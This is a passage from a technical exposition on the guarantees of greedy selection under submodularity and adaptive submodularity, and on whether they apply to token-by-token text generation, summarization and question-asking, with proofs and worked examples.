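Greedy steering by exact best-case values finds the best response because those values account for every possible ending. A greedy method can also do well with a score that measures only what it has written so far, provided the score has diminishing returns, meaning that an addition is worth no more later than it would have been earlier. The method then reaches at least 63% of the best possible score. Mathematicians first proved this guarantee for choosing sets of items. It also holds for sequences, but under conditions that ordinary text usually doesn't meet.

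### Choosing a set

Let $f(S)$ be the score of a set of items $S$, with $f(\emptyset) = 0$. The function is monotone if adding an item never lowers the score. It is submodular if, whenever $T$ contains everything in $S$ and $a$ is an item outside $T$,

$$f(S \cup \{a\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(T \cup \{a\}) - f(T).$$

Greedy selection starts with nothing and repeatedly adds the item with the largest gain. In 1978 Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved that if $f$ is monotone and submodular, the $K$ items chosen greedily score at least $1 - (1 - 1/K)^K$ times as much as the best $K$ items. This approximation ratio is 75% for two items and 70% for three, and it falls towards $1 - 1/e$, or 63.2%, as $K$ grows. It doesn't depend on the number of candidates. *Submodular Optimization Problems and Greedy Strategies* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2019) reviews this result and its extensions, and notes that greedy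 selection can be arbitrarily poor when $f$ lacks such structure.

Suppose a program summarizes a document by picking two of its sentences, and the summary's score is the number of separate facts it covers.

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts covered | 1 to 6 | 7 to 12 | 1 to 3, 7 to 9, and 13 |
| Gain if chosen first | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Gain after sentence 3 | 3 | 3 | – |

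Greedy selection takes sentence 3 first because it covers seven facts. Either remaining sentence then adds only three, for a total of 10. The best pair, sentences 1 and 2, covers 12, so greedy selection achieves 83% of the best total, above the guaranteed 75%. If fact 13 had almost no weight, greedy selection would still start with sentence 3 but would end with barely more than 9 out of 12, so no guarantee above 75% is possible.

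One improvement is to try every first item and finish each attempt greedily, which finds the best pair here. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, analyse this method and versions that try every group of $q$ starting items. For a choice of ten items, trying every first item raises the guarantee from 65% to 69%, but multiplies the computation by roughly the number of candidates. Nemhauser and Wolsey prove that no algorithm using a similar amount of computation can guarantee more.

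### From sets to sequences

A summary of whole sentences may cover the same facts in any order, but the order of tokens in a response nearly always matters. Several groups have extended the guarantee to ordered sequences. Streeter and Golovin, in *An Online Algorithm for Maximizing Submodular Functions*, did so for schedules that divide computing time among several problem-solving programs. Alaei, Makhdoumi and Malekian (2010), in *Maximizing Sequence-Submodular Functions and its Application to Online Advertising*, wanted to allocate search advertisements as advertisers' budgets run down. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2013), in *String Submodular Functions with Curvature Constraints*, were interested in control problems such as choosing the order in which to switch on sensors.

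Write $uv$ for the string $u$ followed by the string $v$, and let $f$ give a score to every string, with zero for the empty one. The guarantee rests on three conditions:

- The extension condition: adding tokens at the end never hurts, so $f(uv) \ge f(u)$.
- The prefix condition: putting text in front of a string never spoils it, so $f(uv) \ge f(v)$.
- Diminishing returns: if $u$ is a prefix of $v$, then $f(ua) - f(u) \ge f(va) - f(v)$ for every token $a$.

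Alaei and colleagues use stronger definitions. They compare a string with every string formed by deleting some of its tokens, at any positions, and require the shorter string to have the lower score and the larger gains. If order doesn't affect $f$, the three conditions reduce to the ones for sets, except that items can repeat.

### Proof of the bound

Let $O = o_1 o_2 \dots o_K$ be the best string of at most $K$ tokens, and let $G_i$ be the greedy string after $i$ tokens. We can assume $O$ has exactly $K$ tokens because, under the extension condition, padding a shorter string can't lower its score.

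Imagine writing all of $O$ after $G_i$. By the prefix condition, the combined string scores at least $f(O)$, so

$$f(G_i O) - f(G_i) \;\ge\; f(O) - f(G_i).$$

The left side is the total gain from adding $o_1, \dots, o_K$ one at a time. At least one of these $K$ gains must be as large as their average. If $o_j$ is the token with that gain, then

$$f(G_i o_1 \dots o_j) - f(G_i o_1 \dots o_{j-1}) \;\ge\; \frac{f(O) - f(G_i)}{K}.$$

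By diminishing returns, $o_j$ would gain at least as much if it came directly after $G_i$. The greedy method considers $o_j$ at that point and picks the token with the largest gain, so its own gain is no smaller:

$$f(G_{i+1}) - f(G_i) \;\ge\; \frac{f(O) - f(G_i)}{K}.$$

Each step therefore closes at least a fraction $1/K$ of the remaining gap to $f(O)$. The gap starts at $f(O)$, because the empty string scores zero, and after $K$ steps at most $(1 - 1/K)^K f(O)$ is left. This gives

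$$f(G_K) \;\ge\; \Big(1 - \big(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\big)^K\Big) f(O) \;>\; \Big(1 - \frac{1}{e}\Big) f(O).$$

In the summary example, the gap falls from 12 to 5 and then to 2, below the proof's upper bounds of 6 and 3.

The bound hardly depends on the extension condition. If the best string is shorter than $K$, the average runs over fewer tokens and the bound still holds. The other two conditions also imply the extension condition. If a token lowered the score after some string, diminishing returns would make it lower the score by at least as much each time we appended it again. The score would eventually fall below that of the token alone, which would violate the prefix condition.

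The prefix condition is essential, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it only has to hold when the greedy method's own prefixes come before the best string. The proof also requires scores for strings that exceed the permitted length, such as $G_{K-1}O$, which is almost twice as long as permitted.

By the same argument, if the greedy method writes $2K$ tokens, it reaches at least $1 - e^{-2}$, or about 86%, of the best score possible with $K$ tokens.

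A weaker guarantee still holds when the greedy choices are imperfect. Alaei and colleagues show that if every step achieves at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the largest available gain, the guarantee becomes $1 - e^{-\alpha}$, which is 55% for $\alpha = 0.8$. Streeter and Golovin measure errors in absolute terms and show that the guaranteed score drops by the sum of the shortfalls. For a score between 0 and 1, a shortfall of 0.005 at each of 100 tokens would subtract 0.5 from a guarantee of at most about 0.63. Streeter and Golovin also note that no efficient algorithm can beat $1 - 1/e$ by a fixed margin on every such problem unless P = NP.

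### Curvature

The 63% figure covers the worst case, in which an item can lose all its value once others are in place. For sets, the total curvature $c$ is the largest fraction of its stand-alone score that any item loses when added to all the others. Zhang and colleagues cite a 1984 result by Conforti and Cornuéjols that greedy selection reaches at least $(1 - e^{-c})/c$ of the best score. When $c = 0$, the score is a plain sum and greedy selection is optimal. The bound falls to $1 - 1/e$, the 63% figure, when $c = 1$.

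In the summary example, sentences 1 and 2 each lose half their value when they come last, while sentence 3 drops from seven facts to one, so the curvature is 6/7. For two items, the exact form of the bound is $1 - c/4$, or 79%, which is 9.4 of the 12 facts. Since the number of facts must be whole, greedy selection has to cover at least 10, and it does.

For sequences, Zhang and colleagues define a backward curvature, which measures how much of a string's value disappears when the best string follows it:

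$$\sigma = \max_{u} \left\{ 1 - \frac{f(uO) - f(O)}{f(u)} \right\}.$$

Here $u$ ranges over non-empty strings of up to $K$ tokens. In the proof, $f(G_i O)$ is now at least $f(O) + (1 - \sigma) f(G_i)$. The rest of the argument is unchanged, and the guarantee becomes $(1 - e^{-\sigma})/\sigma$.

| Backward curvature $\sigma$ | Guaranteed share of the best score |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 79% |
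| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 10 | 10% |

The last two rows go beyond the original theorem. A curvature above 1 means that some prefix lowers the value of the best string when placed before it. The guarantee then weakens gradually, but it can become useless. For example, if an opening worth 0.01 wipes out all the value of a continuation worth 1, the curvature is 100 and the guarantee is about 1%.

Zhang and colleagues also let diminishing returns fail. Their elemental forward curvature $\eta$ is the largest factor by which one token can multiply the gain of the next, so diminishing returns means $\eta \le 1$. If the prefix condition holds for the greedy prefixes, the guarantee is

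$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{K_\eta}\Big)^K, \qquad K_\eta = 1 + \eta + \dots + \eta^{K-1}.$$

With $\eta = 1.1$, a token can raise the next one's value by at most 10%, and the guarantee is 48% for 10 tokens but less than 0.1% for 100. The factors multiply along the string, so even a small increase per token makes the guarantee negligible for a response of ordinary length.

### Testing the conditions on text

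The prefix condition fails whenever a wrong opening ruins a good continuation. If a user asks whether 91 is prime, "No, it is 7 times 13" is a good answer, but putting "Yes." in front of it makes the response contradict itself.

Some rewards penalize early mistakes less. If a program checks only the last answer in a response, a false start doesn't lower the reward as long as a complete, correct solution follows, so the prefix condition may roughly hold. But adding a wrong answer after the correct one would lower the reward, which breaks the extension condition. *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment* (Shin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar assumption, that any text after the end-of-sequence marker only lowers the reward. It replaces diminishing returns with a condition under which shared tokens shrink differences in reward.

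The prefix values from stepwise guidance also violate the extension condition. The average value of a prefix is a weighted mean of the values after each possible next token, so at least one token lowers it unless all are equally good. The same is true of the exponential value. The best-case value can never rise, because each token only rules out endings. In the two-token toy example, starting with A lowers the average value from 0.55 to 0.5, and starting with B lowers the best-case value from 1 to 0.6.

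A score that breaks the extension condition must also break one of the other two, so the 63% guarantee doesn't apply to any of these values unless they stay constant. The toy example confirms this for the average value. When the score doesn't start at zero, the guarantee applies to the increase over the starting score. Greedy steering raises the average value from 0.55 to 0.6, while the best response would raise it to 1. Greedy steering therefore achieves 11% of the possible increase, well below the 75% that would be guaranteed for two tokens.

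But the three conditions are sufficient, not necessary. Greedy steering by exact best-case values breaks them and still finds the best response.

A reward that arrives only at the end, as in the earlier password example, breaks diminishing returns in the most extreme way. Before the last token, all candidate tokens get the same raw reward, so a greedy method that uses this reward chooses every earlier token by its tie-breaking rule.

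Milder cases are common in language. "York" is worth more after "New" than on its own, and a closing bracket is worth something only after an opening one. Alaei and colleagues mention later work that scores sequences with a graph of ordered pairs, so that an item adds extra value when it follows a particular other item. They point out that such scores lack diminishing returns, and that the known guarantees for them are weaker than $1 - 1/e$ and depend on the graph and the sequence length.

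The theorem for sequences also assumes that every token stays available after every prefix. Liu and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails. One item is worth 1.01, but choosing it rules out four others worth 1 each. Greedy selection takes that item and ends with 1.01 out of a possible 4, even though the score is a sum of the item values. A grammar can have the same effect on text if an early token commits the response to a form that cannot include the most valuable content.

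Some restrictions are less harmful. If a summary may use at most one sentence from each source document, greedy selection still reaches at least half the best score. Fisher and colleagues proved this bound in 1978 for a family of constraints called matroids. Under a matroid constraint, if one allowed selection is smaller than another, some item from the larger one can be added to it without breaking the constraint.

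### Coverage scores for summaries

The conditions are much more plausible when the choices are larger units of text and the score measures coverage. Lin and Bilmes (2011), in *A Class of Submodular Functions for Document Summarization*, study summaries made of sentences from the source documents. They observe that several existing methods already maximized submodular functions, though they had not been described that way. Some of these methods add up credits for the concepts a summary covers.

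Lin and Bilmes also prove that ROUGE-N, a standard measure of summary quality, is monotone and submodular over sets of sentences. ROUGE-N counts how many of the N-word sequences in human-written reference summaries also appear in the candidate, up to the number of times each occurs in the reference. Adding a sentence can only raise these counts, but each count stops adding to the score once it reaches its cap, so the gain from a given sentence never increases as the summary grows. A summarizer can't use ROUGE to choose sentences because it doesn't have the reference summaries, so they design a substitute that combines coverage of the source with a reward for diversity.

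ROUGE-2 loses its diminishing returns when the units are single tokens, because the first word of a pair adds nothing to the score until the second is added. ROUGE-1, which counts single words, still meets all three conditions. With one reference summary, a greedy method that adds one word at a time would get a perfect ROUGE-1 score if the length limit allowed, but its output could be the reference's words in any order. The guarantee applies only to the score, so it doesn't cover things readers need that the score leaves out, such as grammar.

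Many summarizers avoid repetition by subtracting a penalty for similar sentences. Lin and Bilmes show that one popular method, maximal marginal relevance, has diminishing returns but is not monotone, so the greedy guarantee no longer applies. They instead group similar sentences into clusters and score each cluster by the square root of the total importance of its chosen sentences. Suppose the summary already contains one sentence, with importance 4. Another sentence from the same cluster, with importance 9, would add $\sqrt{13} - 2 \approx 1.6$, while a sentence of importance 4 from a new cluster would add 2. The greedy method therefore picks the sentence from the new cluster. Adding a sentence never lowers this score.

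Summaries usually have a word limit rather than a sentence limit. Lin and Bilmes use a greedy rule that divides each sentence's gain by its scaled length, which guarantees at least $1 - 1/\sqrt{e}$, or about 39%, of the best score. A more thorough search restores the guarantee to 63%, but they consider it too slow for practical use. Their objectives gave the best ROUGE results they knew of at the time on the 2004 through 2006 editions of a standard summarization benchmark.

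### Choosing several outputs

Diminishing returns also arise when a system makes several attempts at a problem and needs only one to succeed. Streeter and Golovin show this for independent runs of randomized programs, and the argument applies equally to independently sampled responses. If the attempts so far succeed with probability $f(S)$, another attempt with success probability $p$ adds

$$(1 - f(S))\, p,$$

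because it only helps when all the others have failed. This gain shrinks as $f(S)$ grows. An average over many problems keeps the property, so a developer can apply the greedy rule to a whole mix of problems.

For example, suppose half the questions are about algebra and half about geometry. One prompt solves 80% of the algebra questions and no geometry, and another solves 60% of the geometry questions and no algebra. The greedy rule first picks the algebra prompt, which solves 40% of all questions. Running it again would add 8 percentage points, while the geometry prompt would add 30, so the rule picks the geometry prompt next. When attempts take different amounts of time, Streeter and Golovin show that choosing the attempt with the largest gain per unit of time gives an average time to success of at most four times the optimum. Guaranteeing a smaller factor is NP-hard.

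Other systems are built to return a varied set of good responses. *Generating Diverse and High-Quality Texts by Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Jinnai, Honda and colleagues, 2024) samples many candidates from a model and chooses $k$ of them. Each candidate's quality is its average similarity to the whole sample, and the method subtracts a penalty for similarity among the chosen candidates. The paper proves that this objective is submodular. It is monotone only if the penalty is small enough, in which case the $1 - 1/e$ guarantee holds.

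For larger penalties, Jinnai and colleagues describe the guarantee as slightly worse than $1 - 1/e$. That is true when the objective is close to monotone, but greedy selection can do far worse on a non-monotone submodular function. A strong penalty can work like the rule in Liu and colleagues' example. If one candidate is slightly better than the rest but so similar to them that adding any other gains nothing, greedy selection takes it first and ends with little more than the score of one good response, however many it was supposed to choose.

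In machine translation tests, the method still gave more varied outputs than diverse beam search or ordinary sampling at the same average quality. The selection step works on complete responses, so the theorem doesn't cover generating each response token by token.

### Coverage in diffusion decoding

A recent method applies submodularity inside the generation process itself. Diffusion language models start with a response in which every position is masked, and they reveal several tokens at each step in any order. Abu Ayoub, Barbara and colleagues (2026), in *Supportive Token Revealing for Fast Diffusion Language Model Decoding*, add a module called AXON, which looks for "anchors", tokens that would help the model fill in the positions it is still unsure about. The score of a set of anchors $S$ is

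$$C(S) = \sum_{i \in U} \max_{j \in S} w_{ij},$$

where $U$ is the set of uncertain positions. The weight $w_{ij}$ is large if position $i$ pays a lot of attention to position $j$ and the model is unsure about $i$ but confident about $j$.

Abu Ayoub and colleagues correctly prove that this function is monotone and submodular. The weights are never negative, and each uncertain position counts only its best anchor, so adding an anchor $e$ gains $\max\{0,\, w_{ie} - m_i(S)\}$ at position $i$, where $m_i(S)$ is the largest weight that $i$ already has. This gain never increases as the set $S$ grows, because $m_i(S)$ never decreases.

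The theorem has little bearing on the finished text, however. The score measures attention and confidence at one step of generation, not the quality of the response, and the module recomputes the weights at the next step. By default it adds only one anchor at a time, and greedy selection of one item is optimal for any function. A second version keeps adding anchors until their coverage matches that of the tokens the original decoder proposed. The $1 - 1/e$ bound applies to choosing the best set of a fixed size, so it doesn't directly apply to this version.

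AXON often speeds up generation. With the LLaDA-1.5 model and a decoder called DAWN, the default version reduced the average number of model calls on grade-school mathematics problems from 54.2 to 49.5, and accuracy rose from 80.8% to 81.2%. To test the coverage score, Abu Ayoub and colleagues replaced the maximum with a plain sum, which counts each anchor in full even when several help the same positions. Across five combinations of model and task, using the sum took about 2% more model calls, and average accuracy was 40.2%, versus 39.9% with the maximum. Discounting overlapping anchors therefore made little difference in these tests.

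## Adaptive submodularity when outcomes are random

The greedy guarantee for sequences assumes that the gain from each choice is known exactly in advance. When a system asks a user a question or searches for a document, the result is uncertain, but it arrives before the system makes its next choice. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) extends the 63% guarantee to such cases. Its main condition is that the expected benefit of a choice never rises as more results come in. The theory can apply to clarifying questions and document searches, but it adds nothing when a decoder only picks the next token.

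### Items with hidden states

In one of Golovin and Krause's examples, an engineer places sensors around a building one at a time. Each item is a sensor at a particular location, and its hidden state is either working or broken. The engineer knows the probabilities of these states in advance but sees a sensor's state only after placing it. A policy is a rule that picks the next item based on the observations so far.

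Let $f(A, \phi)$ be the score of the chosen items $A$ when the hidden states of all items are $\phi$. Let $\psi$ be the record of the items chosen so far and their observed states. The expected marginal benefit of another item $e$ is

$$\Delta(e \mid \psi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[f(A \cup \{e\}, \phi) - f(A, \phi) \mid \psi\big],$$

where $A$ contains the items in $\psi$. The theory needs two conditions:

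- Adaptive monotonicity: $\Delta(e \mid \psi) \ge 0$ for every item after every possible record.
- Adaptive submodularity: if $\psi'$ contains all the observations in $\psi$ and possibly more, then $\Delta(e \mid \psi) \ge \Delta(e \mid \psi')$ for every item $e$ not yet chosen.

Suppose two sensors would cover the same 10 square metres, and each fails half the time. Before the engineer places either, the second would add 5 square metres on average. It would still add 5 on average if the first one fails, and nothing if the first one works, so learning the first sensor's state never raises the second's expected benefit. Golovin and Krause prove that adaptive submodularity holds whenever the states are independent and the score is monotone and submodular over items paired with their states.

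If the states depend on each other, adaptive submodularity can fail even when the score is a plain sum. Suppose a research assistant can make ten searches and wants to find as many useful documents as possible. Each of ten websites has a useful document with probability 0.11, independently of the others. Ten specialist archives either all have one, with probability 0.1, or all have none. Finding a document in one archive raises the expected benefit of searching the next from 0.1 to 1.

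The greedy policy spends all ten searches on the websites and finds 1.1 useful documents on average. A better policy finds 1.89 on average by trying one archive first, then continuing with the archives if that search succeeds and switching to the websites if it doesn't. The greedy policy therefore achieves 58% of what is possible, less than the 65% that adaptive submodularity would guarantee for ten choices.

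### Proof for policies

Let $F_i$ be the expected score of the greedy policy after $i$ choices, and let $F^\star$ be the highest expected score that any policy can reach with $K$ choices. Under the two conditions,

$$F_K \;\ge\; \Big(1 - \big(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\big)^K\Big) F^\star \;>\; \Big(1 - \frac{1}{e}\Big) F^\star.$$

The guarantee compares greedy choice with the best policy that can also react to observed outcomes, so it is stronger than a guarantee against the best fixed list.

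The proof resembles the one for sequences. It uses a combined policy that makes $i$ greedy choices and then runs the best policy from scratch, ignoring everything learned so far. By adaptive monotonicity, this combined policy scores at least $F^\star$ on average.

Now consider how much the best policy can add after the greedy choices have produced the record $\psi$. It chooses each item $e$ with some probability $w_e$, and these probabilities sum to at most $K$. By the time it chooses $e$, it has made further observations, so by adaptive submodularity the expected benefit of $e$ is at most $\Delta(e \mid \psi)$. Its total expected gain is therefore at most

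$$\sum_e w_e\, \Delta(e \mid \psi) \;\le\; K \max_e \Delta(e \mid \psi).$$

The maximum on the right is the expected gain of the next greedy choice. Averaging over all the records that the greedy choices might produce gives

$$F^\star - F_i \;\le\; K\,(F_{i+1} - F_i).$$

This is the same inequality as in the proof for sequences, so the same bound follows.

The guarantee also holds in weaker form when the assumed probabilities are moderately wrong, which matters if a language model has to predict how users will answer. If extra items never lower the score and the assumed probability of every combination of states is within 20% of the true one, the guarantee falls from 63% to 49%, by Golovin and Krause's robustness result.

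Adaptive submodularity can also save computation. Because expected benefits never rise, an old estimate is an upper limit on the current one, and the program can skip any item whose old estimate is below the best current benefit found so far. In tests, this reduced the number of evaluations by a factor of about 3.5 to 7 on a network of 46 sensors and about 30 to 38 on a network of 357. The sum of the $K$ largest current expected benefits is also an upper limit on what any policy could add, in expectation, with $K$ more choices, which gives a way to check progress during the run.

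### Where generation involves random outcomes

When a decoder picks a token itself, its choice determines the longer prefix, so the result provides no new information. Each item therefore has only one possible state, a policy is a fixed sequence of choices, and the adaptive conditions reduce to ordinary diminishing returns. Because token order matters, the relevant theorem is the one for sequences. The same is true when the decoder draws the token at random, because the draw provides no information about the user or the world.

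A random reward doesn't make the problem adaptive either if it arrives after the response is complete, because it can't influence any token in that response. In the model that Shin and colleagues use, the user's noisy reward arrives only then.

The adaptive theory is useful when the system can't predict the result of a choice. For example, the system might ask the user a question, retrieve a document, or choose an instruction and let the base model sample the next paragraph.

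Sampled paragraphs don't fit the theory well. It assumes that each item has a hidden state from the start and that choosing the item only reveals that state. But a language model's next paragraph depends on everything before it, so the instruction "give an example" leads to different paragraphs after different openings. Golovin and Krause note that their condition doesn't directly cover choices that alter the hidden states.

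We could restore fixed states by imagining that we draw in advance the result of every instruction after every possible prefix. Each item would then be an instruction at one prefix, and almost all items would be unavailable at any moment. The proof would still fail because it runs the best policy from scratch after the greedy choices, and a response can't return to its beginning.

The theory fits better when the hidden facts exist independently of the system's choices. A document's contents don't change when someone retrieves it, and a user often has a fixed intention before the system asks about it, although the wording of the question could influence the answer. Separate attempts at a problem also fit, provided that each starts afresh, without the others in the model's context. If the score is the number of test cases that at least one program passes, greedily choosing which prompt to run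 next has the 63% guarantee, as long as the system has the correct outcome probabilities.

### Eight possible intentions

Suppose a user asks for a text without saying whether it should be short or long, formal or casual, and for experts or beginners. The eight possible intentions are equally likely, and the system can ask yes/no questions. Its score is the number of wrong intentions it has ruled out.

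If $a$ of the remaining intentions would lead to a yes and $b$ to a no, the answer is yes with probability $a/(a+b)$ and rules out $b$ intentions. Otherwise it rules out $a$. The expected number is therefore

$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

The expected benefit of a question increases with both $a$ and $b$. Further answers can never increase $a$ or $b$, so the benefit never rises and the score is adaptive submodular. Golovin and Krause prove this for questions with any number of possible answers. The greedy policy ranks balanced questions higher. Asking whether the text should be short rules out 4 intentions, while asking about one specific intention rules out only 1.75 on average.

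| Question | Intentions left before it | Intentions ruled out | Chance of guessing the intention afterwards | Gain in that chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short or long? | 8 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Formal or casual? | 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Experts or beginners? | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

In the last column, the reward is 1 for a text that matches the user's intention and 0 otherwise. The same three questions now have increasing returns. The greedy policy that counts eliminated intentions still identifies the right one in three questions, and no policy can always do so in fewer. The number of eliminated intentions is therefore a useful substitute for the real reward here, even though the real reward isn't adaptive submodular.

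In this example, a fixed list of three questions works as well as an adaptive policy. Adapting helps when the best next question depends on earlier answers. Suppose the eight possibilities are ranges of length, and each question is whether the text should be longer than some limit. An adaptive policy can halve the remaining ranges with each question and finish in three, while a fixed list needs all seven limits, because leaving one out would make the ranges on either side of it indistinguishable.

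Golovin and Krause also bound the average number of questions that greedy choice needs to identify one of $n$ equally likely possibilities. It is at most $(\ln(n-1) + 1)^2$ times the lowest possible average, or 8.7 times for eight possibilities. An earlier version of their paper claimed a smaller factor without the square, but Nan and Saligrama found a flaw in the proof in 2017.

### Answers that matter only in combination

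Greedy questioning can fail completely when a single answer has no value on its own. Suppose a user wants to know whether to turn a wheel clockwise. The correct reply depends on whether they want to tighten or loosen it, and on whether they see it from the front or the back. Tightening from the front and loosening from the back both require a clockwise turn, and the other two combinations require a counterclockwise turn. The correct reply is an exclusive-or of the two facts, so changing either one reverses it.

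If all four combinations are equally likely, the system has a 50% chance of guessing the direction. Learning both facts raises the chance to 100%, but learning only one leaves it at 50%, so neither question has any expected benefit on its own. If the system may ask two questions, and other questions would each raise its chance by one percentage point, a greedy policy asks two of those and ends at 52%. That is 4% of the possible gain, while adaptive submodularity would guarantee at least 75% for two choices.

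Scoring each question by how many possibilities it eliminates would solve the basic problem, because each of the two useful questions rules out half of the four combinations. But questions about irrelevant facts would also score well. If the list of possibilities included the user's month of birth, the greedy policy would ask about that first, since the answer would rule out eleven twelfths of the list.

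Golovin and Krause use a larger version of this difficulty to show that some adaptive problems are hard for every efficient algorithm, not just greedy ones. In their "treasure hunting" problems, the states of groups of items together encode where a treasure is. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a tiny fraction of the best score, and this fraction shrinks almost in inverse proportion to the number of items. The result assumes a standard conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, and applies even when the score is a plain sum once the states are known.

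Even experts can misjudge whether a problem has adaptive submodularity. In an early version of their paper, Golovin and Krause claimed that it holds for a marketing problem in which the seller sees only whom a chosen customer influences directly. They withdrew the claim after finding a counterexample with three people.

The same thing can happen in a conversation. If a system assigns a 99% probability to a user knowing a technical term, explaining the term has little expected value. The explanation becomes much more valuable if the user's next answer shows that they don't know it.

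### Weaker conditions

Several researchers have asked how much of the guarantee remains when expected benefits sometimes rise. Fujii and Sakaue (2019), in *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity*, measure the departure with a single number, the adaptive submodularity ratio:

$$\gamma = \min_{\psi,\, P}\; \frac{\sum_e \Pr(P \text{ chooses } e \mid \psi)\, \Delta(e \mid \psi)}{\Delta(P \mid \psi)}.$$

Here $P$ is any policy that makes up to $K$ further choices after the record $\psi$, and $\Delta(P \mid \psi)$ is its total expected gain. The numerator sums what each of $P$'s choices would be worth if made immediately after $\psi$. The ratio equals 1 for every record and every $K$ exactly when the score is adaptive submodular. For an adaptive monotone score, greedy choice reaches at least $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ of the best expected score.

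In the wheel example, each question is worth nothing alone, so $\gamma$ is zero and the guarantee disappears. In the archive example, a policy that keeps searching archives only if the first search succeeds shows that $\gamma$ is at most 0.19. This limits the guarantee to 17%, although greedy search achieves 58%.

An advertising example from Fujii and Sakaue applies directly to document retrieval. Suppose exactly one of $K$ documents contains an answer, with equal probability for each. Each miss makes the remaining documents more likely to contain it, so adaptive submodularity fails, but only mildly. The adaptive submodularity ratio is $(K+1)/(2K)$, which is always above one half, so the guarantee never falls below 39%. Fujii and Sakaue also show that the ratio can be arbitrarily close to zero in networks where influence spreads through longer chains.

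The ratio compares greedy choice with policies that adapt. Kusner's earlier definition, from 2014, compared it only with fixed sets of items, and Fujii and Sakaue show that this isn't enough to guarantee anything about the greedy policy.

*Adaptive Sequence Submodularity* (Mitrovic, Kazemi and colleagues, 2019) covers problems where the order of choices matters and outcomes are random. Its main example is a service that recommends films and learns whether the user liked each one. In a graph of the films, an arrow from *The Fellowship of the Ring* to *The Two Towers* represents the value added by watching them in that order, and an arrow from a film to itself represents its value regardless of order. The total score depends on which arrows the sequence activates and which films the user liked.

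At each step, their greedy policy picks the arrow with the highest expected benefit and adds whichever of its films are missing. It is guaranteed to reach

$$\frac{\gamma'}{2d + \gamma'}$$

of the best expected score, where $d$ is the largest number of arrows leading to any one item, and $\gamma'$ is a measure of diminishing returns for arrows, similar to $\gamma$. In the three-film example, $d$ is 3 and $\gamma'$ is at most 0.5, so the guarantee is at most 8%. For text, $d$ could be as large as the vocabulary, because almost any word can affect the value of a later one. With 50,000 tokens, the guarantee would be about 0.001%.

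Mitrovic and colleagues give two arguments that some dependence on the graph is probably unavoidable. One no longer works because it assumed the exponential time hypothesis, that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), and Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). The other argument is that a much weaker dependence would improve on the best algorithm then known for finding dense parts of a network.

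The method worked better in practice than the guarantee suggests. With plentiful training data, versions that reacted to feedback consistently beat those that didn't at predicting Amazon purchases. With only 1% of the data, the graph-based methods also beat the neural networks that Mitrovic and colleagues tested.

*Adaptive Cascade Submodular Maximization* (2020) considers another kind of sequence, in which adding an item can reduce the value of the items already there. Its policy guarantees 12% of the best expected score.

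### Evidence from language models

No one appears to have proved that a realistic reward for generated text is adaptive submodular. The closest theoretical results concern the information a system gains from asking questions, and they assume diminishing returns instead of proving them.

*Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) uses a language model to choose questions greedily and derives the 63% guarantee for the expected information gain, assuming that the entropy calculated from the model, a measure of its uncertainty, is submodular. The wheel example violates this assumption because uncertainty about the correct direction stays at one bit after the first answer and falls to zero after the second. *Whom to Query for What* (2026) extends the approach to choosing both a question and the people to ask, and its guarantee also depends on submodularity assumptions.

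Li and Ma (2025), in *AIM-CoT*, measured more directly how often returns diminish in a real model. Their system answers questions about images and can insert close-ups of parts of the image into its reasoning. It greedily picks the regions that most reduce the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. To test for diminishing returns, they added the same random region to a smaller and a larger set of selected regions and compared the gains. The table shows the reported share of cases in which the gain was at least as large with the smaller set, for Chameleon-7B on two benchmarks.

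| Regions in the smaller and larger sets | M3CoT (2,318 cases) | LLaVA-W (60 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 72.0% | 61.7% |
| 3 and 4 | 63.0% | 68.3% |
| 4 and 5 | 67.0% | 61.7% |
| 5 and 6 | 61.1% | 63.3% |

All these proportions are significantly above 50%, and Li and Ma conclude that the information gain is nearly submodular. But submodularity requires the inequality to hold in every case, and it failed in 28% to 39% of them. The percentages don't show how large the violations were, so we can't calculate a weaker guarantee from them.

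The direction of the test is also a problem. Elsewhere in the paper, $U$ is entropy, which falls when a region is informative. With that meaning, the inequality printed for the experiment holds when the region helps the larger set at least as much as the smaller one. If the program used the formula as printed, the table would show increasing returns in most cases.

Even with the intended direction, the experiment tests ordinary submodularity, since the image is fixed and the system doesn't wait for a random outcome. It also measures the model's certainty about one token, which can be high even when the answer is wrong. The selection method did improve the final answers slightly, as removing it lowered accuracy on M3CoT by 1.1 percentage points with both Janus-Pro-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

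## When shared tokens shrink differences in reward

Instead of assuming diminishing returns, Shin and colleagues assume that when two equally long prefixes receive the same next token, the difference between their scores doesn't grow. They conclude that greedy steering is almost optimal, which would be much stronger than the 63% guarantee. But their proof misses a case, and the corrected bound grows with the length of the response. Their assumptions also imply that no response, however it is chosen, can be much worse than the best one.

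### Learning from feedback on finished responses

In each of $T$ rounds, a user sends a prompt and the system writes a response of up to $H$ tokens, one at a time, without revising any. It then receives a noisy reward for the finished response. Regret is the total shortfall in reward over all rounds, compared with writing the best response every time.

Without further structure, the system can't learn efficiently. In the linear version of the problem, the expected reward is the dot product of an unknown vector $\theta$ and an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response. Shin and colleagues construct a case with two possible tokens, in which each prompt has one randomly placed best response. A near-twin that differs only in its last token is worth slightly less, and everything else is worth nothing. Earlier rounds give no clue about where the next best response is,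 so the regret is at least of order

$$T\left(1 - \frac{1}{2^{H-2}}\right).$$

For 30-token responses, the system would find one of the two rewarded responses about once in 268 million rounds. This argument assumes that the system can't compute the embeddings of all $2^H$ responses before it starts writing. If it could, it would only have to learn $\theta$.

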